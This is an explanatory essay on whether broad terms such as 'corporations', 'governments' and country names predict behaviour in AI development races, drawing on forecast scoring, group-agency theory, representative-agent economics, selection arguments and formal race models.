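# Are "corporations" and "governments" useful units for predicting behaviour in technology races?

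## The question and what counts as a useful unit

A technology race is a contest in which several parties try to develop a technology first because being early brings an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon, and many officials and executives now describe artificial intelligence as a race. Forecasters have to name the parties, and most use broad terms such as "corporations", "governments", "the US" and "China". Critics say these terms cover too many different people and organisations to support good predictions. Defenders reply that broad terms often give better predictions than any more detailed description forecasters could use instead.

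The unit of analysis is the thing a prediction is about. In a technology race, it could be a class of organisations ("Corporations will race to build more capable AI"), one organisation ("This company will race"), or a group of people inside it ("This company's board will overrule its safety staff when a rival gets ahead"). Some of these predictions can be true while others are false. The company might race without its board overruling anyone, because the safety staff agreed or because nobody asked them. Other corporations might race while this one holds back. The forecaster also needs more information for each narrower unit. General knowledge of the business may be enough for a forecast about the class, but a forecast about the board requires knowing who sits on it and how they have voted, which outsiders rarely know.

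The word "race" is itself contested. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that it implies a finish line and a lasting lead, and that AI offers neither. They think knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips, where the advantage rests on factories and tacit know-how. They also consider whether self-improving AI might compound a lead, but doubt that the returns would grow exponentially. A contest without a finish line can still count as a race if being early is valuable enough to make the parties hurry,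 and Arbel and Tokson grant that an American lead is worth having. How long a lead lasts still affects how much hurrying is worthwhile, so parties who disagree about it may behave differently for that reason alone.

### Two simplifications that can fail separately

A person who objects to the claim that "corporations will race" may be objecting to either of two things. One is the class term, a word such as "corporations" or "governments" that covers many separate organisations and makes it easy for a forecaster to treat them as alike. The other is the unitary-actor assumption, which holds that an organisation or state chooses as one mind with one set of aims. Heterogeneity, meaning differences that affect what the parties do, can exist between organisations or within them, and evidence of one kind is not evidence of the other.

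Whether each company acts as a single agent is a separate question from whether the class term "corporations" predicts what companies do. Suppose ten companies are each run by a founder who controls the votes and gets his way. The unitary-actor assumption is about right for all ten, but if five founders want to be first and five are afraid of the technology, "corporations will race" is wrong about five of them. Now suppose that sales, research and safety staff at ten other companies quarrel over every release, but all ten companies release early because they sell to the same customers. The class term predicts all ten correctly, even though the unitary-actor assumption is wrong for each. Defenders of class terms rely on cases like the second when they argue that competition removes firms that hold back. Graham Allison's models of government decisions are the best-known work in a separate tradition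 that criticises the unitary-actor assumption.

Whether a class term is useful also depends on the question. In March 2025, as the Trump administration collected proposals for its AI Action Plan, Fortune (2025) compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and found that the companies did not all want the same things. The prediction that big AI companies would lobby Washington was right about all four, but predicting what they would ask for required considering each company separately. The submissions are not evidence for or against the unitary-actor assumption, since a company files one document however much its staff disagreed over it.

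### "China has made several efforts"

Both simplifications appear in a sentence that Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, criticised in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023). The sentence comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19*, which discussed American limits on the export of advanced chips. A copy on the forum LessWrong, *AISN #19*, still has the original wording: "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". The newsletter then gave three examples: smuggling, buying chips that fell just under the legal limit of performance, and investing in the domestic chip industry.

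Sourbut asked who "China" referred to in that sentence. Writers who use a country's name as the subject of an action usually mean its government or military, and he thought the sentence was false on that reading. Nvidia, an American company, had deliberately worked around its own government's rules to sell more chips to Chinese firms. He then tried other readings.

| Who or what "China" might mean | The resulting claim | Sourbut's verdict |
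|---|---|---|
| The government | It made all these efforts itself | Standard usage, but false |
| The government, at one remove | It allowed or encouraged the efforts because it will probably seize the gains | A big stretch of the language, and it needs a further argument |
| The economy as a whole | An impersonal collective made efforts | Closer to the facts, though economies do not make "efforts" |
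| People and organisations in China | Various parties made various efforts | Better still |
| The government or military, as others see it | Observers believe that it made efforts | A fair point with the right caveat, but not what the newsletter meant |
| The government or military, citing American provocation | It made efforts and justified each one in this way | Clear in meaning, but false here |

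Reading the sentence as a claim about the government assumes that the government is a unitary actor. Reading it as a claim about "people and organisations in China" doesn't need that assumption, so the sentence becomes much easier to defend but less informative. A forecaster who accepts it still doesn't know which people will do what when Washington next tightens the rules.

The Center for AI Safety accepted the criticism and, in its reply, called the use of "China" ambiguous. In the corrected newsletter, it names Nvidia as the designer of the new chip, treats the smuggling separately and writes "the U.S. government" where it means the government. It also cut a sentence about the US and China competing for chips. According to the center, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chip, and Nvidia's competitor AMD was considering a similar chip. These details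 are stronger evidence against using country names than against using broad nouns in general. Someone who assumed that "chip designers will sell whatever the law permits" would have predicted Nvidia's conduct and had reason to expect the same of AMD, while someone who assumed that "the US" wanted to keep chips from "China" would have been surprised by both.

Sourbut also argued that direct competitors gain most from each other's shortages, so Google and Microsoft should care more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. Sihao Huang made a similar guess in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He would bet that an average engineer at Google's laboratory DeepMind thinks about Anthropic and OpenAI, not about beating Baidu's test scores. Neither man offers a measurement. If they are right, a forecaster who treats countries as the competitors will watch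 the wrong rival and expect Google to speed up when Alibaba does.

The people who replied to the post agreed with a good deal of it, but they defended the country names on two grounds.

Stephen Clare objected to Sourbut's remark that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in AI development. Governments set export controls, regulate their domestic companies and pay large subsidies. Clare estimated that subsidies for Chinese chip companies could be as much as $150 billion. American military and space programmes provided early demand for semiconductors. Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang to found the chip manufacturer TSMC and supplied half the starting money. Later events have supported Clare's objection. Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI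 accepted a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6.

Governments can matter without acting as single minds, and Clare did not claim otherwise. For example, a former acting secretary of commerce, writing for Brookings, another Washington think tank, argued that the administration's restrictions on Anthropic damage its own hopes of exporting American AI. He recalled that foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology after the Snowden leaks about surveillance. Clare agreed that describing countries as actors obscures their internal debates. He added that readers allow for disagreements inside the US but are less likely to do so for China. English-speaking forecasters will then rely most on the assumption that a government is a single actor when they predict China's behaviour, which they know less about.

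Other commenters started from the companies. One argued that American AI companies pay taxes and hire in the US, answer to its laws, and would provide it with strategic assets in a conflict while denying them to China, so it makes sense to count them on the American side even without nationalisation. Ben Millwood, offering what he called a layman's instincts, thought American companies would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with Alibaba or Tencent because they share courts, a language and a social world, though he acknowledged that Google gains more from a failure at Microsoft than from one at Alibaba. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* strengthens the case for grouping companies by home country. It argues that the main suppliers of computing power have almost all their AI data centres in the US, and that a company that fled would probably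 lose its competitive position. These arguments make the country a sensible unit for predicting who benefits from a company's success or which government can give it orders, but they help little in predicting whether the company will release its next model early.

### The older source of the objection

Sourbut's complaint is an old one in social science. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that only individuals act in a way that others can understand from the actor's point of view. For sociology, he wrote, there is "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts.'" He saw states and business corporations as both the results of particular people's acts and the ways in which those acts are organised. Heath (2024), in *Methodological Individualism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern form of the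 doctrine, which is that social phenomena must be explained by showing how they result from individual actions, and those actions by the intentions behind them.

Weber thought collective nouns had their uses. Lawyers have to treat a corporation as a person with rights and duties. More important for prediction, people act on their idea of "the state", so the idea itself is a cause of what they do. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson warn that officials who believe in a race with China may bring one about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI promoted that belief, presenting AI to Washington as a contest between nations in a period when both their companies won large defence contracts. A forecaster may therefore need the word "China", even if they think it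 poorly describes whoever is buying the chips, because American officials will respond to what they believe "China" is doing.

Weber wanted to understand behaviour, but a forecaster can often predict it without that understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s. If a drop in the number of young men accounts for the fall, what the remaining offenders were thinking hardly matters to the explanation, and a forecaster could work from the population figures. The philosopher J.W.N. Watkins called such explanations "half-way" and those that go down to individuals "rock-bottom". Group totals can even be steadier than their members. If a tenth of a population loses its faith every year and another tenth finds it, the number of believers stays the same.

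The same entry describes an easy mistake with class terms, which is to assume that each member will do what would benefit the group. Some Marxists argued that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. But an individual capitalist has no reason to help, since he profits by hiring and his rivals get most of the benefit of low wages. A forecast that "the AI industry will slow down because a slower pace is in its interest" would fail in the same way, since a class forecast has to rest on the incentives of the members.

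### Scoring a unit by its forecasts

A unit of analysis is useful for prediction when forecasts that use it are more accurate than the forecasts available without it. "Corporations" can pass this test even if it isn't a true description of anything. Forecasts that use it should be compared with the firm-by-firm judgements people can actually make, not with perfect knowledge of every firm. Sourbut also worried that careless use of country names inflames conflict, which is a reason to avoid a phrase even where it predicts well.

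Accuracy needs a measure. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. In its common yes-or-no form, one takes the probability given to each event, subtracts 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the difference and averages the squares:

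B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast and xᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose eight of ten firms will do something an observer can check, such as releasing a new model within three months of a rival's release. A class forecaster, who knows the proportion but not which firms they are, gives every firm an 80% chance. A firm-by-firm forecaster predicts yes or no for each firm, with a confidence equal to his overall success rate.

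| Forecast | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Firm by firm, right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² | 0.09 |
| Class term, 80% for every firm | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² | 0.16 |
| Firm by firm, right 75% of the time | 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² | 0.19 |
| Class term, 100% for every firm | 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² | 0.20 |

An expert on individual firms beats a forecaster who uses only the class term if the expert is right nine times in ten, but loses if right three times in four. The break-even success rate is 80%, the same as the share of firms that act. The same rule holds generally for forecasters of this kind. If 95 firms in 100 behave alike, the expert has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth consulting, and if the firms split evenly, anything better than a coin toss helps. People who say "corporations will race" seldom attach a probability. Taken literally, as a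 certainty about every firm, that forecast (the bottom row) does worse than the expert who is right three times in four. A class forecaster who misjudges the proportion also does worse: putting it at 60% when the truth is 80% raises the score from 0.16 to 0.20.

The weaker expert does worse partly because of overconfidence. In an example with 64 forecasts, Kolassa splits the Brier score into three components. Uncertainty (0.249) depends only on how often the event happens. Reliability (0.012) is a penalty for stating probabilities that do not match the actual frequencies. Resolution (0.061) is a reward for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution, which is 0.199 after rounding.

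For the firms in the illustration, the uncertainty is 0.16, the same as the class forecaster's score. A calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match the frequencies, incurs no penalty and so cannot score worse than 0.16. The expert who is right 75% of the time does score worse, so he cannot be calibrated, even though his overall success rate suggests he is. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities must average 80%, the base rate, and his cannot because he gives every firm either 75% or 25%. The stronger expert's forecasts of 90% and 10% can average 80%.

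The weaker expert may still know something. If the example is scaled up to 100 firms and he is wrong equally often about those that act and those that do not, he gives 75% to 65 firms, of which 60 act, and 25% to the other 35, of which 20 act. The true frequencies in his two groups are about 92% and 57%. If he had stated those numbers, he would have scored 0.13 and beaten the class forecast. So detail that is too unreliable to replace the class rate can still improve on it, if the forecaster starts from the class rate and moves only as far as his past record justifies. Few people have a long enough record of forecasting boardroom decisions at frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability.

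## Theory: when a group can be treated as one agent

A forecaster who cannot observe a company's internal deliberations may assume that it acts as a single agent (the unitary-actor assumption). This is safe if the company's decisions follow in a regular way from what its members think, but they might not, even when every member reasons perfectly.

### One board, two answers

Three directors agree that their company should release a new product only if it is safe enough and a rival is about to release one too, but they disagree about the facts.

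| | Safe enough? | Rival about to release? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The board releases the product if it votes on each condition and acts on the results, but not if it votes on the release itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit pointed out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that telling a group to debate and then vote does not settle which of the two votes it should hold. The results can differ even more when there are more conditions. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), a majority of three employees accepts each criterion for giving up some pay, yet all three reject giving it up.

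With only three directors, the dilemma would not trouble a forecaster very often. If each director is as likely to say yes as no to each condition, and all the answers are independent, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. With other odds, the figure never exceeds about 13%, as long as the odds are the same for all three directors. The dilemma is more likely in large bodies. If 60% of a big assembly accepts each condition independently, only 36% accepts both, so the two procedures will almost always disagree. In practice the answers probably aren't independent, because directors who are keen to release will tend to find reasons to say yes to both conditions. That makes the dilemma rarer.

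The two ways of voting can also disagree in only one direction. Every director who wants to release accepts both conditions, so a majority for release guarantees a majority for each condition, but a majority for each condition doesn't guarantee a majority for release. A company that votes separately on safety and on the market will therefore release at least as often as a company with the same directors that votes on the whole question. An outsider can use this without knowing how any director votes. The reverse holds when one condition out of several is enough. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which a defendant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second and the third accepts neither. Two of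 the three judges want a retrial, though each ground loses two to one. Likewise, a company that has promised to pause if it sees either of two warning signs will pause no more often by voting on each sign separately than by voting on whether to pause.

Directors who understand the procedure can exploit it. Director B thinks the product is safe but doesn't want to release it, because he sees no rival coming. If the board votes condition by condition, he can stop the release by voting "no" on safety. The minutes will then record that the board found the product unsafe, although two of the three directors think it is safe. A forecaster who concludes from the minutes that the company is worried about safety will expect it to hold back next time, and may be wrong as soon as a rival appears.

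Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about expert panels, summarises an impossibility result that Pettit proved with the political theorist Christian List. If a rule accepts any consistent set of views from the members, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way, it cannot always produce complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like the directors'. Voting on the conditions keeps the group consistent only because it treats the conclusion differently, as something nobody votes on.

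List and Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. They accept that a group is nothing more than people organised in a certain way, but think we sometimes understand its behaviour best by crediting it with beliefs and aims of its own. A board that stands by its earlier findings is a plausible case. If it ruled in March that a product is safe, it may still treat the matter as settled in June, whatever the directors now think privately. Its past rulings would then predict its next decision better than a poll of the directors. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes the philosophical claim. It reports what it calls a first empirical test of whether the dilemma proves that groups have minds, finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the theory is about the design of institutions. On either view,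 it helps forecasters to know the procedure a group uses to make decisions.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that people inside a corporation also have different aims. An executive may pass up a profit for the company because he fears legal liability for himself. Some theorems show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must act as if it were maximising one overall measure of value. Corporations don't meet the theorems' conditions, but the article adds that individual humans don't either. This weakens the objection to the unitary-actor assumption, because forecasters predict individuals well enough for many purposes without assuming that they are perfectly consistent. The argument is a better objection to forecasts that a company will do whatever it takes to win, because the executives who would run the greatest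 risks would collect only part of the gain.

### When the typical firm misleads

People who say "corporations will race" often seem to imagine a typical company and ask what it would do. Economists formalize this idea as the representative agent, an imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for those of a whole group. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that economists should abandon the concept.

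One of his reasons is that the representative may respond to a change differently from the people it represents, because most changes affect some people more than others. He cites Kupiec and Sharpe's study of margin requirements, which limit how far investors can buy shares with borrowed money. A new requirement alters the behaviour of only some investors. Economists can build one representative investor who matches the market before the requirement and another who matches it afterwards, but the two differ, so studying the first gives the wrong answer about the requirement's effect.

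The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose nine developers each use 2 units of computing power to train their largest model, and a tenth uses 32, so the average is 5. If a government then caps training at 10 units, the largest developer has to cut its use from 32 units to 10, and the industry's total falls from 50 to 28, or by 44%. A forecaster who reasoned from the average developer would expect no change, because 5 units is well under the cap. The typical firm is a particularly poor guide to the effects of rules aimed at frontier developers, because those rules are meant to apply to the few companies at the top.

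Kirman also points out that the representative can prefer one situation to another even when everyone it represents has the opposite preference. Jerison constructed a numerical example with two consumers, in which the representative buys exactly what they buy in total in each of two situations. Yet the representative prefers the first situation, while both consumers prefer the second. This can happen because the economist must infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, which don't show how much each consumer got.

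In a race, a group's conduct can also differ from what its members want for a simpler reason. Two companies may each prefer that both slow down, but each may also prefer to go fast whatever the other does, so both will go fast. Someone who treats "the industry" as one agent and infers its preferences from its conduct will correctly predict that the companies will race. But they will also predict that the industry would fight a binding limit on everyone, when both companies might sign one. That second forecast fails because it treats a result of the companies' rivalry as a shared preference.

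A group may not behave like one person even when its members are very alike. Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel showed that only a few properties of individual consumers' demand carry over to a market. Total demand changes smoothly with prices, total spending stays within the total budget, and only relative prices matter. Almost any pattern of demand that meets these conditions is possible. For example, a group of sensible people can choose x when y is available, then choose y when x is available. Kirman and Koch proved that this can happen even if everyone has identical tastes and almost the same income. These proofs do not show how often it happens, which is a question for tests of aggregate equations on real data.

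Kirman also reports, from work by Stoker, two cases in which a representative agent makes some sense. Either everyone decides only on the basis of group-wide facts, or everyone reacts to a change by the same amount. A subsidy illustrates the second. Let Δmᵢ be the extra money that firm i receives and bᵢ the share of it that the firm spends on training models. The change in the industry's spending is

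ΔS = b₁Δm₁ + b₂Δm₂ + … + bₙΔmₙ

If every firm has the same b, then ΔS is b times the total subsidy, regardless of who gets the money. Suppose instead that one firm spends 90% of any extra dollar on training and another spends 10%. A subsidy of $1 billion adds $900 million to training if the first firm gets it and $100 million if the second does. A prediction based on the average firm would be $500 million, which is wrong in both cases. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, by Jackson and Yariv, finds that the conditions are also demanding for preferences. One agent can inherit the structure of a whole population's preferences only under strong restrictions on each individual's preferences, including that they be linear in what the person receives.

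An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied households and then tried to explain its totals as the decisions of a single household. To fit the totals, that household needed odd or unstable preferences, although the households in the model had neither. Someone who says that "the industry has changed its mind about safety" could be making the same mistake. Perhaps no company changed its mind and the cautious ones became a smaller part of the industry. Kirman's related complaint is that when a representative-agent model fails a test, the data do not show whether the fault lies in the theory of behaviour or in the assumption that there is only one agent.

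### Why totals can be predictable anyway

Kirman accepted that variety can sometimes help, recalling the economist Cournot's observation that erratic individuals can add up to very smooth demand if they are different enough. Suppose ten companies each release a model early once a rival's lead passes some threshold. If the threshold is three months for all of them, a small error in measuring a lead of about three months can change the forecast from no early releases to ten. If the thresholds are spread evenly from one month to ten, each additional month of lead brings one more early release, and the same small error changes the forecast by one release at most. With only three companies, each release is a third of the total, so the group's behaviour is much less smooth. And if companies also respond to each other's releases, one early release can set off others.

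Gary Becker showed in 1962 that group behaviour can be regular without any rationality. As Dominic Ricottone's wiki page *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* summarises it, Becker allowed households any decision rule, sensible or not, and relied on the fact that they cannot spend more than they have. Suppose a thousand households with $100 each divide the money at random between bread and everything else. At $1 a loaf, a household can buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average will be about 50. At $2 a loaf, it can buy at most 50, and the average falls to about 25. Demand falls when the price rises, as textbooks predict, even though the households choose at random.

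The argument transfers to races quite well for some questions. If computing power doubles in price and budgets stay the same, developers as a group will train with less of it, whatever they believe about AI. But we can't infer from it which company will cut back, or whether that company will cut research or safety testing first. The argument also holds only when budgets actually limit spending. Becker's reasoning is about the long run, since a household can live beyond its means for a while, as can a company with patient investors. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers still took prices as given. Unlike a single household buying bread, a developer that orders a large share of the world's advanced chips can affect their price.

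Twelve years earlier, Armen Alchian had made a more ambitious argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Businesses can't maximise profit when they don't know what their choices will lead to. Alchian argued that they don't need to, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their results. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving. If the stations move to a different road, the traffic will move too, without any driver changing course.

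In Alchian's example, wages go up and every businessman tells a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the surviving industry uses less labour per machine than before. Asking about motives would not have revealed this. Alchian said explicitly that such a forecast describes the set of firms and need not be true of "any" firm in it. He thought Alfred Marshall's "representative firm" was a set of averages of this kind. Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, likewise says that Marshall first used it to describe supply in an industry whose firms differed. "Corporations" can be a good term in the same sense, as the name of a set with a changing average, even where Kirman is right that no single agent corresponds to it.

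The best-known defence of false assumptions is Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argues that a forecaster can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates angles from formulas, even though he doesn't. Friedman is confident of this because players who couldn't get much the same result as the formulas would not be experts (the passage is quoted in a critical article on Evonomics). So his "as if" argument also depends on selection. Billiard players become experts by making thousands of shots and seeing at once whether each has worked, but nobody has had that kind of practice at releasing a transformative technology ahead of a rival.

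Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational-choice theory, which explains what people do as the best means to their ends, is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained." Protevi (2016) sets out their examples in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Competing firms behave as if they maximised profit, though their managers may have many different beliefs and desires. Political parties are much more predictable than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them. In each case, one would expect anyone who replaced these people to behave the same way.

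A forecaster can therefore ask whether a company in a race would do the same under a different chief executive. A company with six months of cash and one product perhaps would, while the behaviour of one with a profitable parent and years of funding depends much more on who is in charge. But we can't predict from scarcity alone whether a company will be cautious or take risks. The peasants became cautious because they could lose everything, whereas a start-up that will close anyway unless it catches the leader may gamble because it has little more to lose by rushing.

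Kenneth Waltz applied the economists' reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to protect them, so each has to look after its own security. Waltz held that they therefore do much the same kinds of things and differ mainly in how powerful they are. Their behaviour becomes more alike because competition puts careless states in danger and socialisation leads states to adopt the practices of successful ones. He expected states to balance against power. In a world with two great powers, each would do so mainly by building up its own strength, because there is no third great power to ally with. For AI, this suggests that the United States and China will each build up their own capacity if their governments think security depends on it. The theory does not predict whether they will do it through subsidies, military contracts or control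 of private laboratories. Critics have long complained that it neglects domestic politics, which shapes those choices.

### Selection with few entrants and little time

All these defenders except Becker rely to some extent on outside pressure to make organisations alike. Selection pressure works only with enough time, many trials and real penalties for organisations that deviate. The invented figures below show how much its effect depends on the penalties. Half the firms in an industry race at the start and half hold back, and no new firms enter. In the harsh industry, 90% of the racers but only 70% of the others survive each year. In the soft one, generous backers keep almost every firm going.

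| Yearly survival (racers / others) | Racers after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 90% / 70% | 56% | 68% | 93% |
| Soft: 98% / 95% | 51% | 52% | 58% |

After ten years of harsh selection, an expert on individual firms would have to be right more than 93% of the time to beat the class rate, by the break-even rule from the scoring example. In the soft industry 58% is enough, and after three years the expert needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. A race that lasts a few years among well-funded companies looks more like the bottom row.

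Selection is even less reliable when few firms enter. If the harsh industry starts with three racers and three cautious firms, there is a 72% chance that at least one cautious firm is still in business after three years. Survivors may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an observer who met only those winners might credit them with skill. Alchian concluded that a firm's long life proves nothing until we know how many firms started. With half a dozen AI developers and a few years of history, we can infer little from which ones are left.

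The economist in the Chicago story also knew where the petrol was, whereas forecasters of a technology race often don't know what survival will require. Selection favours the fastest company if customers pay for the most capable model, but may remove it first if one serious accident would bring lawsuits or a ban. Alchian saw that firms have the same problem. In a changing environment they can't compare the results of different actions, so trial and error "becomes survival or death" and no longer guides them towards the best policy. A technology that transforms the economy would be an extreme case of such change. If the first company to finish wins everything, the decisive selection comes at the end of the race, too late to have affected how the companies behaved during it.

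Imitation can make a class of firms uniform without any of them going bankrupt, and it works faster than bankruptcy does. Alchian expected uncertain firms to copy whatever seemed to have worked for others. The economist Sidney Winter objected that other firms will have trouble learning profitable conduct if it isn't deliberate, and that weak competition limits the pressure on firms anyway. Copying a product launch is easier than copying a research culture, so we might expect developers to resemble each other more in what they release than in how they make decisions. If five companies follow a sixth, a forecaster can predict the five well by treating them as a class, but only after predicting what the sixth will do.

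The best reply to the problem of time is that a company can be corrected before it fails. Investors can refuse to pay for another year of research, customers can switch to a better product within weeks, and engineers can leave for a rival. A board that sees this coming may replace the chief executive while the company is still healthy. These pressures work on a handful of firms as well as on thousands. They can also affect decision-makers personally. Arbital notes that the law and public opinion often put pressure on individual directors and managers, whatever the effect on the company's expected earnings.

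But investors, customers and staff may want different things. Investors may press for an early release while engineers threaten to resign over it, and a hospital buying software may care more about errors than about novelty. These groups make companies behave alike only where they want the same things and every company depends on them to a similar degree. A founder who controls the votes can ignore shareholders who would remove another chief executive. A laboratory funded by its parent company's profits can operate for years without customers. To judge how far generalisations about corporations apply to a particular company, a forecaster has to find out who could stop its managers and what those people want.

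## Formal race models: what changes when the players differ

Even managers whom nobody can stop have to think about their rivals. Game theorists study this by writing down what each player wants, knows and can do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. A player's reaction function describes how much it does in response to what its rival does, and in equilibrium every player is responding to the others in this way. In such a model, a forecaster can make one firm more eager to win, keep everything else the same and see which predictions change. The results follow from the model's assumptions, which real firms may not fit.

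### A race won by cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team receives a capability c at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins.
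4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

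Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

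s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when μ = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
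| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be safe, but that doesn't offset the added risk in close races. More teams usually add risk too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. In one such case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

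The teams in this model differ in capability only by chance, and they all have the same enmity, although Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. It is easy to add to the two-team case without information. If μ = 1 and the teams have enmities of 1 and 0.5, the hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the milder team about 0.78, and the risk of disaster is 28%. A forecaster who gave both teams the average enmity of 0.75 would have predicted 33%, which is fairly close. But the forecaster would miss that the hostile team wins 60% of the time, and that the milder team, which would take every precaution against an equally mild rival, gives up about a fifth of its safety because its rival is more hostile.

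### More racers, and a prize not worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety's only drawback is that it sets a team back in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm must instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

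The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below it, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Some invented numbers show why this is rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and success is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to anyone else. Winning the race is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, and losing it to a rival who takes the same risk is worth −40. A firm that is sure somebody will build AGI prefers to build it first, though it would be better off if nobody did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions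 the "suicide region" and finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even there. In such a race, a chief executive can warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development without contradicting himself, so forecasters shouldn't take the warning as a sign that the company will slow down.

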